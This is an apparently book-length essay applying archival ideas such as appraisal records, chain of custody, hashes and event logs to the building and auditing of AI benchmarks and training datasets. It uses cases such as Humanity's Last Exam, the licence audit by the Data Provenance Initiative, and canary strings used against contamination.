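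Even with perfect identifiers, it is hard to estimate the uncertainty of scores on a very small benchmark. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions and found that clustered standard errors gave misleadingly narrow ranges at small sizes. They recommend Bayesian methods, but when questions are related, the analyst still needs to know which ones belong together.

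Keeping the information takes little effort by comparison. CoNLL-2003, a collection of text for language-processing research, comes with its document boundaries marked. More than two decades after the collection appeared, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) used these markings to compare samples of whole documents with samples of single sentences. Sampling by document cut the effective sample size by a factor of 1.6 to 3.1, depending on the threshold studied.

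### Whether digital files have an original order

All of this assumes that digital material has an arrangement worth preserving. Jefferson Bailey argued in 2013 that archivists had taken the idea of original order from paper records, and that born-digital material, which never existed on paper, has no original order. A computer stores a file in whatever spaces are free on the disk, so the pieces of a single letter may be far apart. Opening the file can alter it, for instance by updating its last-used date, and the computer may write the new data somewhere else. Programs also leave temporary copies that the author may not know about.

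A clerk had to put the town's letter in one place in one file, but a database can list the same letters by date, sender or subject, depending on the query, and none of these lists is the original. Bailey wanted archivists to stop ranking the fonds and original order above other kinds of context, though he wasn't asking them to abandon either one altogether. He expected searches, links and text analysis to let readers build their own arrangements.

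*Respect Des Bits*, a Library of Congress post from the same month, takes nearly the opposite view, though it doesn't mention Bailey. In it, Trevor Owens argues that beneath what appears on screen, every disk holds a definite sequence of bits when it reaches the archive. He compares this sequence to layers of sediment, in which an object's position helps to explain it. Archivists can preserve the sequence by copying the entire disk, bit by bit. If they copy only the folders, they keep the order that the user saw but lose the one underneath. Converting the files to a new format takes the copy even further from what the archive received.

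Matthew Kirschenbaum, whose work on digital storage Bailey had drawn on, objected in a comment on the post that software determines where the bits go, so their order on the disk is "a wholly algorithmic artifact". He had once mapped a file across the sectors of a floppy disk, and called the exercise satisfying "but also pointless". He still favoured copying whole disks, but admitted that it was very hard to find cases where the extra detail changed anyone's understanding of the past. Another commenter noted a modest practical use for nearby data on a disk, which is that software searching for social security numbers can recognise a nine-digit number by the letters "ssn" close to it.

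For benchmarks, Owens's advice would mean saving each exam paper exactly as the compiler downloaded it, alongside the extracted questions. This is worth doing, mainly because a compiler who forgot to record the position of question 14 could find it in the saved paper. An auditor would learn almost nothing from where the file's bits were stored on the compiler's disk.

Bailey's argument about sequence mostly holds for benchmarks too. Evaluators usually put each question to a system separately, so shuffling the file doesn't change the score. Order does matter when a question depends on an earlier answer, or when an exam runs from easy to hard, because position is then a clue to difficulty. Even an order that nobody intended can matter. While building JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues used a program that alternated between correct and incorrect statements as it rotated through pairs of instructions.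 The two cycles ran in step, so the choice of instructions gave away the answer. A column of position numbers is enough to preserve such evidence, and the compiler can then shuffle the items freely.

However, his point about databases makes it more important to record how items are related. A database can return 1,000 questions in any order, but it can pick out the 20 from one exam paper only if somebody recorded which paper each question came from.

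## Recording what was selected and what was rejected

A compiler who takes seven questions from a twenty-question exam paper can record where those seven came from and how they fit together, but that record omits the other thirteen and the compiler's reasons for rejecting them. Archivists have the same problem whenever they discard something, so they document appraisal, the decision about what to keep.

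### Why archivists document appraisal

Suppose a historian finds no complaints about bridge tolls in the ministry's papers. Perhaps nobody complained, or a clerk burned the letters, or an archivist in 1950 threw them out as trivial. If the archivist noted "toll complaints, 1880–1910, twelve boxes, destroyed as routine", the historian at least knows that people complained. Without the note, she might write that the tolls were popular.

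In 2002, the South African archivist Verne Harris described what reaches researchers from apartheid-era government archives as "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver". Officials destroyed some records on purpose and others by accident, and archivists then kept only part of what survived. An appraisal record covers only what the archivists rejected, but those are the losses they can document themselves.

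Archivists also worry about appraisal because they often can't reverse it. Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024), in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, point out that material an archive turns down may be destroyed, which limits what anyone can learn later. Benchmark compilers can keep what they reject more easily, because text questions don't need shelf space and a laptop can hold every one they have rejected.

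### Four levels of decision at the Hoover archives

Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, describe how one institution does this, based on an interview with archivists at the Hoover archives in Stanford, California. Decisions there happen at four levels:

1. A committee sets the mission statement, which names the topics the archive exists to document. The statement is itself the written record of this decision.
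2. A committee also writes the collection development policy, which states what the archive collects, what it doesn't, and where and how staff should look for material.
3. Professional curators appraise each body of material on offer. They ask whether it fits the mission, how rare it is, whether its provenance is authentic and what value it will have for future generations. They record their evaluation and the decision.
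4. Processing staff go through the accepted material by folder or by document. They may discard items that are irrelevant or that would invade someone's privacy. They index the rest and update the finding aid.

Someone who discards a letter at the fourth level applies a policy that others wrote earlier, so a later reader can check the decision against that policy. The equivalent for a medical benchmark would have four steps, in this order: a statement of what the benchmark should measure, a list of acceptable sources, a decision about each examination board's papers, and a decision about each question. The dates of the first two documents matter because a compiler who writes them after finishing the selection can make the rules fit the result.

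### Jo and Gebru's proposal

Eun Seo Jo, then at Stanford University, and Timnit Gebru, then at Google, thought that machine-learning researchers collected data in a "laissez-faire" way, taking whatever was plentiful online. They wanted a more "interventionist" approach, and they drew lessons from archives and libraries in five areas:

| Area | Archival precedent | Proposal for machine learning |
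|---|---|---|
| Consent | Mukurtu, software that lets Indigenous communities label their own material and control access to it | Seek out underrepresented groups, and let contributors answer in their own words and mark what is sensitive |
| Inclusivity | Mission statements, such as the Schlesinger Library's commitment to documenting women's lives | Publish a mission statement with each dataset and invite additions that fit it |
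| Power | Library consortia, whose members share costs and holdings | Form data consortia, so that smaller institutions can afford careful collection |
| Transparency | Appraisal records and several layers of review | Record what goes into a dataset and what comes out, and have several people supervise at several levels |
| Ethics and privacy | Professional codes, with loss of membership as a possible penalty | Make data collection a full-time career with enforceable codes |

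The transparency proposal is the most useful for auditing benchmarks. Jo and Gebru compared archival description with datasheets, the questionnaires about datasets that Gebru helped propose in 2018. But they stressed that archivists also record how they reached their decisions. Their argument relies little on provenance itself.

Jo and Gebru's case study was WebText, the text OpenAI used to train its GPT-2 language model in 2019. OpenAI had collected about 8 million documents by following links from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. It skipped some sections of Reddit because of sexual or offensive content, and removed Wikipedia articles because they would have complicated testing. Jo and Gebru doubted that upvotes measured quality, since bots and careless voters cast some of them. They also cited a survey showing that Reddit's American users were disproportionately young, male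 and urban. They found no account of when OpenAI had collected the links.

They then drafted a mission statement that WebText might have had, covering its source, size, purpose and filters. They also drafted one for a companion dataset of American English from people who seldom write online. They suggested building this dataset by collecting oral histories in rural and immigrant communities and asking committees of experts to rule on sensitive material.

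Jo and Gebru's first draft describes WebText as "completely non-interventionist" apart from the upvote threshold and the removal of Wikipedia. This leaves out the blocked sections of Reddit, which they had mentioned a little earlier. If two researchers arguing for better records can forget an exclusion, compilers shouldn't write lists of exclusions from memory. It would be safer to generate them from the filtering code.

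Jo and Gebru conceded several limits. Machine-learning datasets are usually much larger than archival collections, and nobody had tested whether the methods would scale. Full-time staff and careful documentation cost money and cause delays. Many projects are commercial, so their owners have reasons to keep data private and to concentrate on likely customers. Selective collecting also gives the selectors power, and outsiders may put political pressure on them. To address this last problem, they proposed spreading decisions over several people and levels, though fewer people would still work on the data than in a community archive.

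Most of these objections are weaker for benchmarks. A benchmark of 2,500 questions is closer in size to a few boxes of letters than to WebText, so people can read all of it. In 2020 Jo and Gebru wrote that multiple levels of review and record-keeping were "unheard of" in machine-learning data collection. Five years later, one prominent benchmark went through several levels of review, and its compilers published numbers for them.

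### Humanity's Last Exam as a funnel

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, released Humanity's Last Exam in 2025 because leading models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, report that nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, and co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted. The version in the journal Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), sets out the selection as a sequence:

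| Stage | Number remaining | Who or what decided | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts by contributors | More than 70,000 | – | – |
| Submissions | About 13,000 | Four to six AI models | The models fail to answer the question |
| Candidates | 6,000 | Reviewers with graduate degrees | One to three reviews, scored from 0 ("discard") to 5 |
| Public benchmark | 2,500 | Organisers and selected reviewers | A second review and final approval |

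Fewer than 4% of attempts became public questions, but a contributor could alter a question and try again. The organisers encouraged this when a model had reached the right answer by bad reasoning. The 70,000 attempts therefore don't show how many different questions the models answered correctly. The reviewers rejected only some of the 3,500 candidates missing from the public benchmark, because the organisers kept others for a private test set.

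The rule for multiple-choice questions is also unclear. Phan and colleagues state in one passage that a question passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing, and in another that at most one model could answer it correctly. Four models attempted each question that included an image. If only one of them answered a five-option question correctly, their average was 25%, above the 20% expected from guessing, so the question would pass the second rule and fail the first. This probably affects only a few questions, but an auditor trying to repeat the selection would have to guess which rule the software applied.

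Human reviewers had rubrics for discarding questions that were unoriginal, out of scope or easy to find online, and the organisers estimated that reviews would take three to five minutes per question. The organisers didn't expect reviewers to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. This was understandable with 13,000 specialised submissions, but it meant that a question could pass both rounds without anyone except its author having worked out the answer.

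Later compilers have also selected tasks in successive stages. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark built from professionals' own work, lists five: finding experts, submission and editing, a first review, turning the task into working software, and final acceptance. Engineers try out each task before final acceptance, which should catch some faults that a five-minute reading would miss.

### Later checks of the answers

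Phan and colleagues audited two samples of 200 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They used the first to identify common faults and then removed or revised other questions with similar problems. They used the second to estimate that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public benchmark. The sampling error is about five percentage points either way.

After outside critics questioned the answers in biology, chemistry and health, the organisers reviewed a set of those questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question. Phan and colleagues defended the lower figure because a lone reviewer sometimes didn't know about a decades-old paper that supported the answer. That is a fair point, but a question is also an awkward test of a machine if qualified experts keep rejecting its answer until someone shows them an old paper.

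The organisers also invited the public to report errors and recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full. They removed questions that models could answer only with a web search, if a manual check confirmed that the answer was easy to find. They also announced a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling.

In February 2026, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba published a much larger revision. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, sorted all 2,500 questions into three groups:

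| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and then verified | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 46% includes revisions that changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, which doesn't affect scores, so it isn't an error rate. The test results give a better estimate of the share of questions with changes that could affect scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points on the whole benchmark (33% to 43%) and 38 points on the questions where the team had changed the wording or the answer (14% to 52%). If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up about 26% of the test. Most of the other models' results give nearly the same share.

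One corrected question was about a technique in which a small AI model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the larger model should accept the draft if both models are identical. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because the hardware introduces tiny numerical differences between computations. The revisers changed this to exactly 100%, as the theory implies.

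The higher scores warrant some caution. AI models helped to flag suspect questions and propose repairs, so the revisers may have moved some answers towards those that models tend to give. Two of the models Alibaba tested were also its own Qwen models. But human experts made the final decisions, and the Qwen model with published before-and-after scores gained about as much as its competitors.

The revision is very well documented. Zhai and colleagues give each question a status, mark whether a fault lies in the wording, the explanation or the answer, and note the changes they made. They kept the uncertain questions and labelled each with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. Many of these questions are in engineering and the humanities, where the team didn't attempt repairs because correctness is harder to establish, so the "uncertain" label partly reflects the team's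 limits.

### How a difficulty filter concentrates errors

The selection method could have produced a high error rate even if the contributors were careful. Suppose a compiler has 1,000 candidate questions, and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them (5%). She wants a hard test, so she keeps only the questions that a certain model fails. The model gives the true answer to 70% of the questions.

The model answers 665 of the 950 sound questions correctly, and the compiler discards those, leaving 285. All 50 miskeyed questions survive because the scorer marks the model wrong even when it gives the right answer. The finished benchmark has 335 questions, so filtering has raised the share with wrong keys from 5% to about 15% without introducing any new errors.

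If *e* is the share of candidates with wrong keys and *a* is the model's accuracy on sound questions, the error rate after filtering is:

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*))

A stronger model makes the problem worse, because it removes more of the sound questions:

| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Miskeyed questions kept | Error rate in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
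| No filter | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 70% | 285 | 50 | 15% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

The calculation assumes that the model never agrees with a wrong key, but it sometimes will, especially if the mistake is common. If the model matched the key on 10 of the 50 miskeyed questions, the filter would remove those 10 and the error rate would be about 12%.

The model check for Humanity's Last Exam let through roughly 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, so it could have multiplied the error rate by as much as 5.4. Errors in 3% of attempts could have become errors in 16% of submissions. This estimate is rough because contributors made repeated attempts and reviewers later removed some bad questions. Still, it shows that an error rate of around 15% can occur without careless contributors.

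An auditor who sees only the 335 finished questions in the invented example can't tell whether the question writers were careless or the filter concentrated a few mistakes. She could find out by checking the rejected questions. If she rechecks 100 of the 665 at random and finds no wrong keys, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of the rejected questions have wrong keys. Combined with the 15% error rate in the benchmark, that puts the error rate before filtering between 5% and 7%. It would then make sense to recheck every question that survives the filter, and hiring new writers would help little.

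The rejected questions also help in interpreting scores. If the filtering model repeated its answers, it would score 0% on the finished benchmark, even though it could correctly answer 70% of the original questions. A perfect system would score only 85%. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which describes Humanity's Last Exam, acknowledges that low scores were "partially by design". GPT-4o, one of the models in the filter, scored 2.7%, above zero because models don't always give the same answer twice. Grok 2, which wasn't in the filter, scored only 3.0%, so the questions were hard for at least one other model of that generation. We would also need to test Grok 2 on the rejected questions to know how much harder the selected ones were.

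### Appraisal in the filtering of training data

Compilers of training data make similar choices on a far larger scale. Desai and colleagues argue that when developers filter web text for quality, offensive language or private information, they are doing appraisal, whether or not they call it that. Judgements about whose writing is worth keeping underlie these filters, even though they look technical.

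Their example is C4, a widely used collection of web text. Its creators discarded every page containing any word from a list of "bad words". Later researchers found that this filter missed much of the harmful language and removed a disproportionate amount of text that mentioned sexual minorities or used African American or Hispanic-aligned English. A benchmark compiler who screens questions with a similar list could lose medical questions about sexual health, and nobody reading the finished benchmark would notice they were missing.

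Developers use some training filters to prevent benchmark contamination. Desai and colleagues compared four training collections and found four different approaches. WebText's creators removed Wikipedia for this reason. The Pile's creators mentioned the problem but chose not to address it. ROOTS's creators didn't discuss it in their public documentation. Dolma's developers removed documents that contained paragraphs from selected benchmarks. This filter can't protect benchmarks that the developers hadn't selected or that didn't yet exist, so anyone checking for contamination needs to know which benchmarks it covered and when it ran.

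Desai and colleagues want developers to document how and why they chose and excluded data, even when they can't share the data itself. This has become harder to do in plain words because some filters are now trained models. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) describes such filters, including one trained to distinguish curated text from ordinary web pages. A word list is easy to publish and criticise, but the nearest equivalent for a trained filter is to identify the model and its version, the examples it was trained on, and the score below which it rejected a document.

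However, counting what a filter removes takes little work at any scale. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an experiment in filtering text about dangerous biology out of training data. A blocklist removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from the final stage. After a model rechecked the flagged documents in the final stage, the share removed fell to 4.96%. Because the paper reports both figures, readers can work out that the model cleared nearly half of the documents the blocklist had flagged in that stage.

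### A minimal selection record

A benchmark compiler could adapt all this into a short record. For the invented benchmark of 335 questions, it might look like this:

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and scope, with a date | Difficult questions on general medicine, in English; written 3 March, before selection began |
| Candidate pool | 1,000 questions from 50 exam papers, downloaded 10 March |
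| Each filter, in order, with its exact rule | Reject a question if the model answers it correctly in one try |
| Who or what applied the filter | Model name and version; scorer version 1.2; no human review |
| Numbers before and after | 1,000 before, 335 after |
| Reason for each rejection | "Model correct", listed against 665 question identifiers |
| Location of rejected questions | Complete file held by the compiler; access on request |
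| Checks on both groups | 15 wrong keys in 100 kept questions; none in 100 rejected |
| Later changes | Date, question, old answer, new answer and reason |

Filtering software can produce most of these entries automatically. Recording human decisions takes more effort, but reviewers who already score questions against a rubric can add a reason code in a few seconds. The check on both groups takes the most work because specialists have to go through 200 questions. That amount of work seems reasonable for a benchmark that companies will cite when they announce new models.

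The compiler may be unable to publish the rejected questions. An examination board might own the copyright, or contributors might have agreed to publication only if the compiler accepted their work. The compiler can then treat the questions as closed files, listing only an identifier and a reason for each. An auditor could inspect the full files under an agreement.

Such a record can't include questions that were removed before the compiler collected her candidates. If the examination board had already withdrawn its most disputed questions, or the website had deleted some, she never saw them. The best she can do is note where and when she collected the 1,000 candidates, so that someone else can look for an earlier copy.

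## Tracking copies, versions and access

The compiler in the last example recorded where and when she collected her 1,000 candidate questions, because the website might change them. Her benchmark needs similar records once she publishes it, because other people will copy it, correct it, convert it to new formats and post it elsewhere. An auditor who reads a score a year later needs to know which copy the developer used and who had already seen the questions. Archivists usually establish that a paper record is the right one by tracing its custody.

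### Jenkinson's unbroken custody

In the classic account, *A Manual of Archive Administration* (1922), Hilary Jenkinson defined archives as documents drawn up or used in an official transaction, then kept by the people responsible for it, or their legitimate successors, in their own custody and for their own information. An archivist had to be able to show an unbroken line of responsible custodians from the original office to the present. On a strict reading, a bundle of documents that had spent ten years in a stranger's attic was no longer an archive, even if nobody had opened it.

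The bridge file might have passed from the registry clerk to the ministry's record store and then to the national archives. Each custodian kept the file as part of the job, had little to gain from altering it, and would have to answer for a missing page. A reader who can trace these transfers doesn't need to examine every sheet for signs of forgery.

Jenkinson guaranteed that a file is the one a ministry used, not that its contents are true. If an engineer inflated the cost of a bridge in that file, perfect custody preserves the inflated figure.

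The method also depends on a single file kept in one place. Whoever holds the file controls it, so if a clerk destroys the official's complaint, no copy remains.

### Why custody is weaker for digital files

A popular benchmark exists in thousands of copies, and nobody can tell an exact copy from the compiler's original. A researcher may download it from a host that took it from another host, so a complete list of custodians would be long and of little use. Anyone with permission to edit a hosted file can change an answer, and people who later download the file may not notice.

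*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) discusses Iris, a table of flower measurements used to test classification algorithms. People had used it for years before they discovered that several versions were in wide circulation. In one, the 90th flower has a petal length of 5 centimetres instead of 4. Another has wrong entries for the 35th and 38th flowers. Iris has only 150 flowers, so misclassifying one lowers accuracy by two thirds of a percentage point, and scores published on different versions may not be comparable.

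Corrections also spread slowly. A dataset of German bank customers, hosted by a repository since 1994, had documentation that mixed up the codes for eight variables. For housing, the documented code for renting actually meant that the customer lived rent-free. A researcher traced the data to the papers that first described it and donated a corrected version in 2019, but the faulty version was already in wide use.

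### Hashes, versions, logs and repositories

Digital archivists have replaced much of Jenkinson's chain of custody with tools that check the file itself. The simplest is a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 hash has 64 characters, and changing one letter in one question produces a completely different code. Nobody has found a way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

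If a benchmark's compiler publishes its hash in March, an auditor can calculate the hash of a developer's copy in November and compare the two. A match shows that the files are bit-for-bit identical, no matter how many people have handled the copy. In this respect a hash is better than a chain of custody, which always depends on people's accounts of how they handled the file.

But a matching hash is not evidence that the first file was correct or compiled honestly. If the compiler typed B instead of C as the answer to question 14 before she calculated the hash, every exact copy contains the mistake and passes the check. Copies also pass if she had quietly dropped the questions that a sponsor's system got wrong. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, because saving the questions in another spreadsheet format changes the hash even if the wording stays the same.

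She should also deposit a copy of the hash with someone else, because if the only copy is on the same web page as the file, an intruder can replace both.

A *version identifier* distinguishes one state of a benchmark from the next. It may be a simple number, such as 1.1, or a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that leads to a description of the file even if the file moves. *A curated global dataset of open science initiatives and policies* (2026) describes a dataset that uses both a DOI and a hash. Its compilers run a website whose contents may change, and they also deposited a fixed file of 1,186 records, dated 8 October 2026, in a public repository. The DOI identifies this file, and the hash lets users check that their downloads match it. The compilers add that their public code doesn't record every decision they made by hand. The DOI and the hash can't supply that missing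 information.

They used MD5, an older hash that still catches corrupted downloads but offers little protection against a dishonest supplier, because researchers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash.

A version identifier helps only if researchers cite it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts many benchmarks, gives every saved version of a dataset its own identifier. But its standard loading software fetches the latest version unless the user asks for an earlier one, so two researchers who name the same benchmark may have tested on different questions.

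*Event logs* come closest to Jenkinson's list of custodians. PREMIS, a standard that the Library of Congress maintains, sets out what archivists should record about the preservation of digital files. It covers objects, events, agents (people, organisations or software) and rights. Each event has a type and a date, and can have an outcome and links to the objects and agents involved. A simplified log for the invented medical benchmark might look like this:

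| Date | Event | Agent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Capture | Compiler | Downloaded 50 exam papers and recorded their hashes |
| 2 April | Ingestion | Repository | Received version 1.0, with 335 questions; hash matches the compiler's |
| 2 July | Fixity check | Repository software | Hash still matches |
| 9 September | Modification | Compiler | Changed the answer to question 14 from B to C; issued version 1.1 with a new hash |
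| 15 September | Access | Repository | Gave one auditor the rejected questions under an agreement |

A reader can tell from the log that a score from August was calculated with the wrong answer to question 14. But the log contains only what its keepers chose to enter, so it is more convincing if the repository keeps it and the compiler can't edit it.

The Open Archival Information System (OAIS) describes the organisation that would do this work. Space agencies developed it, and it became an international standard in 2003. It defines an archive's responsibilities but doesn't require particular software. Under OAIS, a depositor sends a submission package, which the archive turns into an archival package for long-term storage. The archival package contains the files and their identifiers, history, relations to other material, hashes and access conditions. The archive then makes dissemination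 packages for its users.

Separating the archival package from the public one suits benchmarks well, because the archival package can contain everything while the public package omits the answer key. An archive that follows OAIS has accepted responsibility for the files and has procedures for looking after them, but this is little evidence that a particular answer is right.

### What the licence audit found

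Information about a dataset can also disappear as people copy and repackage it. The best-known evidence comes from *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which AI and legal researchers audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections. Developers used these datasets for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a language model to particular tasks. The researchers excluded datasets related to common benchmarks such as MMLU, so their results apply to benchmarks only indirectly, through the platforms that host both kinds of data.

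For each dataset, annotators looked for a licence that its authors had given to the data itself, as opposed to the accompanying code. They then compared the permitted use with the entries on three websites. The counts they published give these results:

| Website | Datasets with no licence listed | Datasets with a licence listed | Listed licences in a different category from the auditors' |
|---|---|---|---|
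| GitHub | 1,339 (72%) | 519 | 170 (33%) |
| Hugging Face | 1,289 (69%) | 569 | 309 (54%) |
| Papers with Code | 1,299 (70%) | 559 | 81 (14%) |

*Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* (MIT News) reported errors in about 50% of the datasets when a journal published the audit in August 2024. That figure is easy to misread, because on Hugging Face the auditors disagreed with 54% of the licences listed but only 17% of all the datasets, most of which had no licence listed. In 175 of the 309 disagreements, the auditors had found no licence for the data. Mahari and colleagues suggest that contributors often mistook the code's licence for the data's.

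The auditors' headline figures for overly permissive labels, 16% to 29% depending on the website, also need care, because the published counts add up to them only if a blank entry for a restricted dataset counts as too permissive. Still, the auditors cut the share of datasets with no known licence to about 30% by going back to the original papers and pages. Much of the missing information already existed there, but the hosts had not carried it over.

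The group later argued, in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), that existing tools each deal with part of data provenance and that no complete system exists. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) audited nearly 4,000 datasets and compared their licences with the terms of their sources. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content came with restrictions on commercial use. A host can therefore copy a dataset's licence accurately and still mislead users, if the dataset's creators had no right to grant it.

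*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large collection of openly licensed text, used the Initiative's tools and labels to select datasets with open licences and recognised public-domain sources. Someone compiling a benchmark could do the same before copying questions from a revision website.

### Who has already seen the questions

Jenkinson wanted to stop people altering records and wouldn't have minded how many read them, since a file is just as useful to the next historian after it has been read. But a benchmark loses some of its value each time a developer trains on it, so its custody record needs to cover who reads it as well as who edits it.

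Contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, is often accidental, because developers collect web pages by the billion. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of C4, the filtered web text, which found up to 14.4% of the test examples for various language tasks word for word in the training data. It also cites a study of the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which found that up to 10% of test images had duplicates in the benchmarks' own training sets. The researchers who found the duplicates released a corrected version with new images, but others kept using the original.

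The most direct protection is a private test set. A custodian keeps the questions, runs each system on them and publishes only the scores. Longjohn and colleagues recommend this for leaderboards and point to Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, which already does it. However, if the custodian tests a company's model over the internet, the company's servers receive the questions, and their secrecy depends on the company's promise not to keep them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the answer key. Publishing who has access to which questions, as Epoch AI now does for FrontierMath, lets readers judge part of the risk of a leak.

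Compilers who publish their questions can add a *canary string*, a long random code that appears in every file of the benchmark and almost nowhere else. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, helped to popularise the idea. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. An auditor can later prompt a model with the beginning of the code. If the model completes it, its training data probably included a document containing the code.

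A canary string works only while it stays attached to the questions. A student who pastes one question into a forum won't include the string. Testing whether a model can recite the string doesn't establish whether it saw the questions, because it may have learned the string from an article about canary strings, or have seen every question and still be unable to recite it. Developers must also choose to filter out text containing the string, and do so without mistakes. In 2023, OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its published GPT-4 results because parts of the benchmark had accidentally got into the training data.

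Auditors who suspect contamination can search the training data if they have it, but most don't. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, which distributes models that anyone can run. The share of downloads going to models whose developers disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Companies that keep their models on their own servers rarely release their training data.

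The alternative is to look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour, such as unusual confidence about a question's exact wording. In 2025, Yujuan Fu and colleagues tested several assumptions behind such methods and found that the methods could perform about as badly as random guessing on text from the main stage of training. If a sentence appears once among trillions of words of training text, a model may learn from it without memorising it. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of provenance in language models, describes a similar difficulty in tracing models' answers to their sources. A system can keep a link to each source as it works, or someone can look for a likely source afterwards, but that search may fail if the source is proprietary.

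### Tracing the ancestry of training sets

*RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined published training sets for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and found a great deal of overlap. In RLVR, a model attempts problems with known answers, and software rewards it when its answer is right. The training data therefore consists of questions with answer keys, much like a benchmark, and developers often build new sets by filtering and rewriting old ones.

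The team traced each question to its "atomic source", the website, competition or other project where someone first collected or wrote it:

1. They gathered the training sets and the older collections behind them, and removed the instructions that different developers had wrapped around the questions.
2. They calculated a hash of each question and went through the collections in date order, so that identical questions were linked to their earliest known appearance.
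3. For questions that remained unmatched, they used software that compares meaning, and checked the proposed matches by hand.
4. If 1% or more were still unmatched, they looked for a missing source, added it and started again.

They ended up with 1,450,827 questions and traced all but 4,074 to 20 sources. Most of the training sets were variations on a small number of shared sources. The two largest sources were a collection of school mathematics, with about 342,000 questions, and a collection of olympiad problems, with about 297,000.

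Huang and colleagues then compared the training sets with 14 mathematics benchmarks and found 36,148 training items that closely matched test questions. Some developers had included entire benchmarks. In other cases, the matching copies were formatted differently. One problem, about a game between Archimedes and Brahmagupta, appears in both a training set and the MATH-500 benchmark with slightly different spacing and equation marks. Comparing hashes would not link the two copies, but the software that compares meaning gave them a similarity of 0.98 out of 1.

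Another pair was harder to recognise. Both problems are about moves on a row of nine cells, but one asks for a formula in terms of *n*, while the other sets *n* to 40 and adds a genie who grants wishes. The first problem's answer is the formula, and the second's is 200,293,447, the formula's value for *n* = 40. The pair's similarity was 0.9002, just above the 0.90 the team required to count a match. The team saw many more matches around 0.80, especially where someone had turned a multiple-choice question into an open one, so the true overlap is probably larger than the team's count.

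The total of 36,148 is a count of items in training sets. The same test question can be in several of them, so the total doesn't show how many test questions are affected. It also doesn't show which models trained on them.

"Leakage" can also be a misleading word for overlap between a training set and a benchmark. DeepMath-103K, a training set from February 2025, contains a problem that also appears in BeyondAIME, a benchmark released that June. The problem can't have come from a benchmark that didn't exist yet, and both datasets probably took it from an older source. A model trained on the problem still has an advantage on the benchmark. A canary string couldn't have prevented this, and the benchmark's compiler could have avoided it only by searching for existing copies before accepting the problem.

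Huang and colleagues also trained models on two of the training sets with and without the overlapping questions. Removing the questions did not lower average scores. For the larger model trained on DeepScaleR, the average rose from 24.4% to 26.1%, and the score on a 2024 competition rose from 16.9% to 23.4%. They suggest that the leaked questions may have been poor training material. The competition has only 30 questions, so the 6.5-point gain is about two questions. These results are weak evidence that contamination is harmless, particularly for models that train on the same questions many times.

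Reconstructing lineage afterwards took a lot of manual work, because the team had to read old papers to untangle collections that reused one another. Some papers and datasets had disappeared, so the team could trace several branches back only to about 2014. A source identifier on each question would have spared them most of this work.

### Who could look after benchmarks

Someone has to keep the hashes, logs and private questions after a research project ends. Longjohn and colleagues, who help run a dataset repository at the University of California, Irvine, argue that benchmark repositories should do more of this work. They want repositories to issue DOIs, assign a new version number whenever a file changes, name a person who will answer questions, and review datasets before release. A repository is a more credible keeper of the log than the compiler or the developers because it is independent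 of both.

Reviewing content is harder. Some large repositories, including Zenodo, see themselves as infrastructure and don't review data. General repositories also don't have specialists in every field. Longjohn and colleagues suggest recruiting volunteer curators, similar to journal editors, and certifying repositories that meet a standard, but concede that nobody knows which incentives would work. It seems sensible to start with versions and hashes, which software can handle, and leave disputes about the answer to question 14 to people with medical training. Private test sets would need more than an ordinary repository, because the custodian also has to run the models.

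A custodian also needs a way to withdraw a bad dataset. Luccioni and colleagues examined six prominent datasets that their creators had withdrawn or partly removed, and found that three had disappeared from their websites without explanation. One was MS-Celeb-1M, a set of face photographs that Microsoft deleted in 2019 after an investigation showed that some were of private individuals who hadn't consented. Less than two months later the set was available again on a file-sharing site, and researchers used the data in hundreds more papers. Deleting the official copy had little effect because Microsoft, unlike the ministry, didn't hold the only copy.

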